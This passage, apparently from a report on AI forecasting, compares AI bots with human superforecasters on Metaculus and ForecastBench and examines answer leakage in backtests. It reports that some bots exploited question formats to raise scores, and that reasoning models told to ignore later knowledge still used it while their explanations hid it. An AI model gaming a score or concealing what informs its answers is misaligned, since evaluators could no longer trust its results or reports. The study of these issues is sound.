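points above the midpoint of their two scores. A difference of 18 points corresponds to *r* = 1.2, for which the gain is only 0.4 points. The midpoint was itself 0.6 points below the Pros' score in spring, so an equal average of the two teams would have done about as well as the Pros alone.

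For questions like these, a ministry that could pay for only one of the two teams would lose very little accuracy by using the bots, and it would get its answers in hours. This is the best evidence so far for replacing human forecasters with AI, but it only covers replacing Pros, because the tournament had no team of epidemiologists or regional analysts.

### Individuals, question types and large teams

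Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. On the shared questions in spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and only two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, outscored the tenth. In summer, according to Wilson, four of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Taking the median of a team's forecasts removes errors that its members don't share, which is one reason the teams could be level when the individuals weren't. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had probably gained some of this benefit before Metaculus took any median, because they could read one another's forecasts and comments. A single Pro's ranking therefore partly reflects what the group knew.

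The ranking is also based on total points, which penalizes bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on the 71 shared questions it answered, a higher average than six of the Pros, but it finished fifteenth. Bots often miss questions because of ordinary faults, such as an outage at the model's provider. Those faults would also matter to a ministry that needed a forecast during an outbreak.

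The bot team's score also depended on the type of question:

| Question type | Shared questions, spring 2026 | Q2 2025 score | Spring 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | 27 | −23.2 | 3.47 |

These samples are small, and *FutureEval Spring Results* warns readers not to rely on them. The question format may also explain part of the bots' lead on numeric questions. Bots submit a distribution by program, while people shape one by clicking on a screen. When the answer had to be a whole number, some builders had used this to put all of a bot's probability on whole numbers, which raises the score without better knowledge of the event. Metaculus changes a question's format when it finds this happening. The system also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, so the bots aren't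 penalized for their worst answers.

Adding more bots to the team eventually made it worse. In summer, the team of the ten best scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the bot team had been in 2024. In spring, accuracy began to fall once the team grew past ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots. The extra bots were weaker forecasters, and many bots run on the same few models, so their errors cancel out less than those of 274 independent people would. A ministry that averaged every AI forecast it could find would do much worse than one that chose a few bots by their record.

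The results of the top ten bots also don't apply to an ordinary chatbot. One of Metaculus' own simple bots, which run a single prompt five times, won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, but in spring 2026 the best of them, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came eighteenth. An official who types a question into a chatbot is using something closer to that bot, or worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the programs built around the models in the best bots improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

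### The Metaculus Cups

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually in the same contest. It runs in seasons, with new topical questions each week and a prize pool of $5,000. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was in first place, people were second and third, and bots were fourth and fifth, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished the season in the top two places, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026), and so won the Cup for the first time.

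AI looks stronger in the summer Cup than in FutureEval, where Pros took the top four places in the summer season. Luck could account for much of the difference, because a Cup has only about fifty questions. The leading Pro in the spring FutureEval season averaged 25.3 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 18.9 to 31.7. Over fifty questions, that interval would be about 18 points wide, while the averages of all ten Pros were within 7 points of one another. A contest that short can separate good forecasters from poor ones, but it can't reliably rank ten good ones.

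Alexander compared the spring results with the standings partway through the summer and found that only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Two bots from the spring top ten were also still there, but Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to fortieth.

Competing for first place also rewards boldness. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 95%. The bolder forecaster will score higher four times in five, even though their logarithmic score would be 14 points lower on average over many such questions. In a short contest with hundreds of entrants, some forecasters who exaggerate will get lucky and are likely to finish above more careful ones. This affects people and bots alike, but it makes the winner's methods a poor guide to whom a ministry should trust.

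Percentile rankings in the Cup mislead too. One of Metaculus' simple bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, below the middle.

De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen and so has an interest in AI forecasting doing well, compares Cup results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI has equalled human forecasters. That seems right. Finishing first shows that a bot can compete with the best people who entered. The FutureEval comparison is better evidence of how the two groups compare, because Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions and kept the Pros' forecasts hidden.

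### Is there a ceiling?

If the bots keep improving, the case for replacing human forecasters will get stronger each year. But in a passage that Alexander quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. They argue that some events have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance makes them unpredictable beyond a certain point, and that people are already close to that limit.

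FutureEval tests almost exactly this kind of human team, and its results so far have not contradicted the prediction. The Pros scored higher than the bots in all six seasons, although the margin in the last two was too small to show a real difference. FutureEval is an imperfect test because it covers business, sport and science as well as geopolitics, and Metaculus has not published separate scores by subject. The prediction is also vague about what counts as "meaningfully" better and how much AI counts as a simple tool. If Pros rely more and more on language models, the scores could stay level even though AI is doing most of the forecasting on both sides.

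Some AI developers told Alexander about results that seem to contradict the prediction. One said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes him, but points out that an AI can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need several hours for each one. An AI could therefore profit from speed and persistence without forecasting any given question better than a person. Finance may be an exception. Preseen's bot beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better than the best people at financial questions and very slightly worse at everything else.

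The argument for a ceiling depends on how much of the remaining error is irreducible. On a scale that Harford explains, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters and the best AI systems both score about 69 on this scale in the benchmark ForecastBench, and nobody knows how much of the gap to 100 any forecaster could ever close. According to Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article in *The Economist*, the key question is whether such a limit exists for both people and AI.

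In the spring results, the head-to-head scores varied by about 18 points from question to question, so at least one team was still making avoidable errors. If both teams had reached the limit using the same information, they would have given the same probabilities, and every score would have been zero. The teams have also moved much closer together since 2025. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because two forecasters approaching the same limit must come to agree. But if the Pros and the bots read the same news and consult the same models, they could also agree closely while still being far from the limit.

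Alexander generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, but admits that he cannot decisively refute this prediction. If AI reaches the level of the best people and stops there, he thinks there may be something special about the human level, and that Kapoor and Narayanan could also be right about other skills, such as persuasion. If AI far surpasses the best people, he would expect the same to happen with other skills. He proposes waiting to see, and thinks a year should give a good idea of the answer and two years should settle it.

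His timetable is reasonable for tournament questions. Metaculus' simple bots have been improving by about 0.9 points a month. The bot team would have scored about 2 against the Pros in summer if it had gained on them at that rate after spring, and about −1 if it had stopped improving. It scored −0.26, with an interval wide enough to include both. Gaining at that rate would put the bots about 10 points ahead by spring 2027, a lead that 99 questions would be enough to detect. By November 2026, Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. FutureEval's results support "equal", to within a few points. Among these tournaments, only the Cup and Market Pulse support "beat", and both rank individual forecasters.

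### What the tournaments sample

A FutureEval question has a deadline within a few months and written criteria for deciding the outcome. In spring, Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions, mostly because of problems deciding it. Cancelling badly defined questions is sensible in a contest, but a ministry can't do that with the questions it faces. It may care more about whether an outbreak is "under control" than whether confirmed cases pass 1,000 by a given date.

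The answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was no. Metaculus' prompt includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, which suits questions like these. That reminder could be bad advice at the start of a war or a bank run, but a few months of questions, most of them about uneventful situations, won't reveal the problem.

The 99 shared questions cover 17 subjects, including pandemics and nuclear risks, with an average of about six questions each. Even good forecasts on all six would be very weak evidence of a bot's skill in a subject. So a health ministry can't learn from the tournaments whether the bots are as good at forecasting outbreaks as they are at forecasting company filings. Good Judgment makes a related complaint about ForecastBench. It says its clients bring it new situations and emerging risks on which there is little data, while many of the benchmark's questions need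 only a sports database or a climate record.

Alexander asked AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040, a question no tournament would include. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. The estimates are close, but all three forecasters could have made the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040.

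## ForecastBench: a standing benchmark with an older human baseline

Metaculus' tournaments compare bots and Pros on about a hundred shared questions a season. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, is much larger. The institute releases 500 questions every two weeks, with deadlines from a week to ten years away, and outside teams can enter their own AI forecasters. The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters rests largely on ForecastBench's leaderboard. But the superforecasters on it made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the leading AI systems have answered none of those questions.

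### How it compares forecasters who answered different questions

Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from published data series. These include counts of riots and battles, economic statistics, share prices and tables on Wikipedia. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from September 2025. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period of the previous year. Another asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later.

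The other half are market questions, which come from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket and the forecasting sites Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the same round, one question was whether the CDC would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before the end of the year. That is much closer to what a health ministry would ask. For each market question, forecasters receive the market's price or the site's crowd forecast from ten days before their forecasts are due, and they may use it however they like.

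Because entrants answer different questions, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price scored 0.10 and the forecaster 0.08, the adjusted score is −0.02.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. Suppose that on the 2024 questions the superforecasters scored 0.10 and an older model scored 0.14, and that on the 2026 questions the older model scored 0.18 and a new system scored 0.14. The superforecasters and the new system each beat the older model by 0.04, so the method ranks them as equals.

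That is fair only if the older model was equally good in both years. If it got worse as its training data aged, the 2026 questions would look harder than they were, and the new system would look better than it was. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the institute limits this problem by dropping a model from the difficulty estimate once it is more than a year past the end of its training data. No single model can then link July 2024 to the summer of 2026, so the comparison has to pass through several models, and each step adds some error.

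For market questions, the adjustment assumes that a market price in 2026 is as hard to beat as one in 2024. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, the adjustment underrates the newer systems.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has reported results on the Brier Index, on which superforecasters and the best AI systems both score about 69. The index equals 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew that claim in an addendum to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026). On a single question, √*B* is the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, which a forecaster can reduce on average by exaggerating. Over hundreds of questions this incentive almost disappears, because the square root is taken after the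 Brier scores are averaged.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first compared 39 superforecasters, 500 members of the public and 17 language models on 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with the market crowd's forecast in its prompt. Without that forecast, the best model scored 0.136. The gap between the superforecasters and the best model, even at 0.122, was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). However, the scores partly measured agreement with the crowd, because *ForecastBench* scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast.

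The models did even worse on pairs of events, where they had to estimate the chance that both would happen, only one would, or neither would. The best model scored 0.130. The researchers had not asked the superforecasters about pairs. They instead multiplied the superforecasters' probabilities for the separate events, as if the events were unrelated, and even this crude method scored 0.076.

Those models are now long out of date. By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues drew a straight line through the models' progress and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the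 public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before giving a final probability. Its p-value was 0.41 in a one-sided test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

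As with Metaculus' summer result, a high p-value doesn't prove that the two are equally good, and this one is based on little data. The superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions, which together count as much toward their overall score as their 521 resolved forecasts on dataset questions.

The institute raised most of these concerns itself. It warned that the comparison with 2024 gets less reliable over time, that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals suggest parity more than superiority. It also promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results from it had appeared by early December.

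### What Good Judgment objects to

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has published the most detailed criticism of ForecastBench, and much of that criticism can be checked.

Its main objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, two years ago. This is a serious weakness, since superforecasters working today would have AI tools of their own. The old baseline probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because bots also came close to current Pros on Metaculus in 2026, as Wilson reported.

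Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although its own research found that teams do better than individuals. According to Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters worked alone for roughly the first half of the nine-day experiment, then could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. So they had some of the benefit of a team, but only for a few days and without updating their forecasts over the following months. Each question had an average of eight forecasts, and sometimes only three. A basic order from Good Judgment has at least 16 superforecasters on each question, according to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

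The questions are a bigger problem for a ministry. Good Judgment complains that they differ from the ones its clients ask, and this is true even of some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Developers also know which databases the dataset questions come from and can practise on them, which the superforecasters of 2024 could not do. Good Judgment adds that it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its client work, but it calls that sample small and gives no figures, so outsiders can't assess the claim.

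Another objection is that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Luck seemed a fair explanation in the spring, when four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in March and three of them slipped back by April. It is a much weaker explanation for the 17 entries that beat the human score in July, even though several came from the same developers and probably made similar errors.

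### The copier line

The most relevant objection for rare risks is that forecasters see market prices, so a model can score well by copying them, without any information of its own about the event. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the price itself in 26 of 122 cases.

In August 2026, Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying the market price. ForecastBench measures a market question's difficulty by the market's own Brier score, so a forecaster who always submits the price on the due date gets an adjusted score of zero. Forecasters see a price ten days older, which is slightly less accurate, and copying it gives a Brier Index of 70.93. Dominus calls this score the copier line. The table shows how other forecasters scored on market questions on about 11 August, with each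 index converted back to a Brier score.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price that forecasters see | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
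| Cassi's system of May 2026 | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models are ordinary language models without search or other tools. Their forecasts were much more accurate when they were given the market price, but repeating that price unchanged would have been more accurate still.

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, using 423,396 forecasts on questions that had resolved. With that many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the entries it flags. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

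Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the test uses the adjusted score, and therefore the more recent price from the due date. A system with web search could have looked that price up, but a model that had only its prompt could not. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries did no better than the due-date price, and 75% did no better than the older one. Most entries therefore failed to improve on the price they were given. Whether a few significantly improved on it is less clear, because the test compared them with the due-date price, which was harder to beat.

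Two forecasters came close to beating the market. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters had −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016, p = 0.017). Neither result is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that readers can accept both results without the correction, because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis began.

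That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard before anyone knew an outcome, but less well for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system in July because it already led the leaderboard, and a forecaster picked for a high score will look impressive when the same score is tested again. The evidence that superforecasters can improve on a market price is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that Cassi can, despite Cassi's smaller p-value. Their intervals overlap almost completely, so the data can't show which forecaster is better.

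Like the machines, the superforecasters were given a market price with all 90 of their market questions. Their written reasons mention it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. They improved on the market price, but this result doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

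Cassi's system deliberately uses market prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe its design as of early 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system made its own forecast and compared it with the market price, and if the two were far apart, a language model reconsidered the forecast. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, about twice the margin by which its May system leads the superforecasters on market questions. Without a price to check against, Cassi might well have ranked below them.

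The methods of other entrants are mostly unknown. One anonymous entry among the top 30 put 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. It may have copied the market, but about half of all market questions have prices below 5% or above 95%, where an independent forecaster could easily be just as close.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, measures how much information each forecast adds to the market price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading language models added close to zero, and the amount did not grow with model size. Superforecasters added about ten times the threshold or more, although that figure comes from a single round. Tiwari and colleagues similarly found that forecasts from smaller models brought no detectable improvement to Polymarket prices. If a busy market exists, a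 ministry can therefore use its price free of charge, and most AI forecasters would add little.

The published human score can also change even if the forecasts stay the same. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they were behind, at 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Their published score fell because the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions before converting scores to the Brier Index, and that average rose by 37% in four months as harder questions resolved. Cassi's system did overtake the superforecasters on the adjusted score, which is the number to follow over time.

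### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The comparison was a backtest, with controls meant to keep the AI from learning the outcomes. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched the market.

The AI's written explanations suggest why. Before the April 2026 decision, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, it started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. An AI that does this will be about as accurate as the market, but a finance ministry that already watches futures prices would learn almost nothing from it. If the market were badly wrong, the AI would probably be wrong too.

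Superforecasters have predicted the Fed's interest rate decisions better than the market has. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that the *Financial Times* found them 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's favourite example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI's forecast fell below 90%. The Fed did cut, but one correct forecast of 100% shows very little. Their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than that of a 92% forecast, and their penalty under the logarithmic score would have been infinite if the Fed had not cut. Forecasters this willing to claim certainty may also put the chance of a disaster at 0%.

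The Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions. Good Judgment uses it to draw the broad conclusion that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot avoid following a market that overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung towards no further rate rises. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. That is a good reason to distrust this design, but a developer can also block an AI from seeing prices. Its forecasts would then probably be less accurate but add more information beyond the market price, as in Tiwari and colleagues' test.

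### When there is no price to start from

Few people trade on whether a new virus will kill a million people or whether two nuclear powers will go to war in the next twenty years, because such contracts pay out so rarely and so late. Where a crowd forecast does exist, it may be poor. A Metaculus estimate of Ebola cases, for example, was a quarter of the true count. An AI that moved its forecast towards that estimate would have taken on some of its error.

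ForecastBench provides only limited evidence about how well AI forecasts without a market price. On market questions, the baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. That figure understates what a good AI forecaster could do, because those models can't search for news and some of them are old. They were also improving quickly. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that models without prices were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, more than twice the rate for models given prices. According to Dominus, the institute plans to retire the leaderboard that tracks this progress.

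The results are more encouraging for AI on dataset questions, which come with a current value but no crowd forecast. Many systems now appear to beat the superforecasters of 2024 on these questions. A ministry could reasonably take this as a sign that an AI would do well at forecasting whether weekly Ebola cases will be higher in a month, once there are case counts to work from. Forecasting whether an unknown disease will start to spread is different, because there is no data series to extend. The benchmark's long-range forecasts can't yet show how well AI would do at that either, because most forecasts resolved so far are short-term and the first ten-year ones won't resolve until 2034.

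Parity on single events also doesn't show that AI is equally good at conditional forecasts, such as how many people will die if the border stays open. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to still thought them worse than top superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a new test.

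The institute could easily run the missing comparison by giving the best AI systems and a new group of superforecasters the same market questions, with the prices removed and the market sites blocked. Neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters have a published score under those conditions. A high rank on market questions is therefore evidence that a forecaster can improve a probability that many people have already worked on. A ministry that has no such probability should give that rank little weight and look instead at the system's results on dataset questions, if the risk resembles them at all.

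## Tests on past events and the problem of leaked answers

If a risk has no market price and no useful data series, a ministry might test an AI forecaster on past disasters instead. In a backtest, the tester picks a past date, gives the forecaster only the information available then, asks about events that have since happened, and scores the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes live tests, which ask about future events, as the gold standard, but acknowledges that waiting months or years for outcomes is impractical for developers who want to compare each new model with the last. For pandemics the wait could be decades, and the system would be obsolete by then. A backtest could instead use past events such as the 2008 financial crisis, the 2014 Ebola epidemic and COVID-19.

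Suppose the ministry asks the AI to estimate, as if it were 1 December 2019, how likely a new infectious disease is to kill more than 100,000 people by the end of 2020. The AI gives a probability of 90%. That estimate may reflect good reasoning, but the AI's training data also included a vast amount about COVID-19, and the ministry can't tell from the answer which one produced it.

### How the answer gets in

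Answers leak most obviously through the model's training data. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a language model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Those answers are easy to catch, but "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" also appeared 3.6 times as often in answers about 2020 as in answers about 2019, and a tester could mistake any one of those for foresight. In another test, the model used candidates' biographies to pick the winners of very close US House elections with 70–80% accuracy, although such elections should be nearly impossible to predict.

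Testers can avoid this by using only events from after the model's training data end, which rules out COVID-19 for every current model. The published end date is only a guide, however. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end date for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told that model that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This could have been a guess, because by October the press had already discussed a visit. Only the model's release date sets a firm limit on how recent its training data can be.

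An AI forecaster tested on past events can also find the answers through web search. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for information on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using a date filter to limit results to pages from before each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

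Many of these pages were old but had changed since they were first published. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and had been updated since. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the outcome. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, it shows that there was no war by 2024.

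El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much leaked information helps. On 93 questions, a language model scored 0.242 with clean pages only, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it. They had picked those questions because the answer had leaked, so the average gain over a whole backtest would be smaller. Leakage was also more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, and the share would probably be higher still for a test set in 2019.

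A search can leak the answer even if every page is old and correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, even though Wuhan is a very large city. They can't prove that later events caused this, but such a ranking could point a forecaster towards a virus in a backtest set in December 2019.

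The choice of questions can also leak answers. Someone writing questions about late 2019 today will think of pneumonia in Wuhan and forget the outbreaks that came to nothing, so a forecaster that always predicts disaster will look more accurate than it is. Paleka and colleagues give a subtler example. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in a similar way, and an AI that can tell it is being backtested could infer the answers to such questions without forecasting.

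Finally, the answers to many questions about a crisis depend on whether the crisis happens. An AI that guessed there would be a pandemic in 2020 would do well on questions about air travel, school closures and share prices. A hundred questions about that year may therefore provide little more evidence of forecasting skill than one.

### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers have tried to keep past events usable as tests by telling the model to ignore everything after the test date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with two groups of Metaculus questions. About 200 questions had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and about 275 resolved after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023.

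If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, because Metaculus users found them almost equally hard (their early forecasts scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones). But the instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It removed 91% of the advantage on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events, such as COVID-19, is harder to suppress.

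Reading the models' explanations doesn't reliably reveal leaked answers. Models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after January 2023 in 98.8% of their explanations, yet they kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did (0.097 against 0.067 in Brier score). Disguising the event is also unreliable. After Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from transcripts, a model could still identify the company 70% of the time. A new coronavirus in a large Chinese city would be much easier to recognise.

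### Testing for leakage

A tester who can't prevent leakage may still be able to detect it. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose about 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the language model Llama 3.3 only Kodak's name, its stock symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model could answer "unknown", but it assigned "up" a probability of more than 99.9%.

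Gao and colleagues measure a model's recall by the total probability it assigns to "up" and "down". For share prices, this peaked in 2020, at an average of about 0.88. For a similar question about companies' investment, it peaked in 2008 and 2020. Recall was therefore highest for the crises that a risk analyst would most like to use as tests. It was below 0.0001 on all 7,806 queries about dates in 2024, after the training data ended.

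They then asked the model whether each of 91,357 headlines was good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. When the reading was one step more favourable, the next day's return was 0.14 percentage points higher if recall was zero and 0.30 points higher if recall was complete. This suggests that memory improved the readings, although famous events may simply move share prices more. In a placebo test on headlines from 2024, the extra effect of recall was no longer statistically significant. This gives only limited support to the memory explanation, because recall was practically zero for every headline that year and so barely varied. The readings still predicted returns in 2024, so the model had some real skill.

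Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examine the reasons a model gives for a prediction. They split the explanation into separate claims and look up when each became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction score from adding that claim, over every possible order of adding the claims. The leakage rate is the share of the total Shapley value, counting negative values as positive, that comes from claims dated after the test date.

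Suppose the ministry's 90% forecast rests on three claims. The historical frequency of pandemics and the growth of air travel each have an influence of 0.1, and the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020 has an influence of 0.6. Only the lockdown claim leaked, but it accounts for 0.6 of the total influence of 0.8, so the leakage rate is 75%.

On 1,942 old questions, three models given only an instruction about the date had leakage rates of 1.0% to 5.2%. Letting them search with a date filter raised the rates to between 4.7% and 13.1%. Also checking each claim and discarding any that postdated the cutoff lowered the rates to between 0.8% and 1.8%, with Brier scores at most 0.015 worse than with unchecked search. On 827 questions that resolved after the models' training, where memory couldn't help, the rates were below 1% without search and 17% to 19% with it. This suggests that the measure responds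 to leaks, but a low rate is only mildly reassuring, because memory can improve a forecast without appearing in the explanation.

### Why the score alone can't settle it

A simpler check is to compare an AI's scores on questions from before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this can raise false alarms. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved after each model's training had ended, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. A model whose training ends in December legitimately has more information relevant to January than to June, so its scores can show the same pattern as leakage.

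They also prove that no amount of backtest data can separate the two. Let *m* be the AI's measured Brier score on old questions, *m*₀ the score it would have got honestly, and *L* the improvement from leakage, so that

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*.

The backtest gives only *m*. If *m* is 0.10, the AI may have an honest score of 0.10 and no leakage, or an honest score of 0.25 and leakage of 0.15. Because a Brier score can't exceed 1, the leakage *L* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. Adding more questions doesn't narrow that range.

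Leakage also improves scores most on questions with surprising outcomes. Zhang and Stadie assume that a model's memory of the outcome moves its forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the leak-free forecast to the outcome. If the leak-free forecast has a Brier score of *b*, the leaked forecast has a score of (1 − *w*)²*b*, an improvement of *w*(2 − *w*)*b*. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome therefore gives three-quarters of the improvement from moving it all the way.

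If an honest forecaster in December 2019 had given a deadly pandemic a 2% chance, the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.96. A faint memory of the outcome, with *w* = 0.3, would raise the forecast to 31% and improve the score by 0.49. For an event that happened after an honest forecast of 90%, the same memory would improve the score by only 0.005. Memory therefore improves scores most in backtests on crises.

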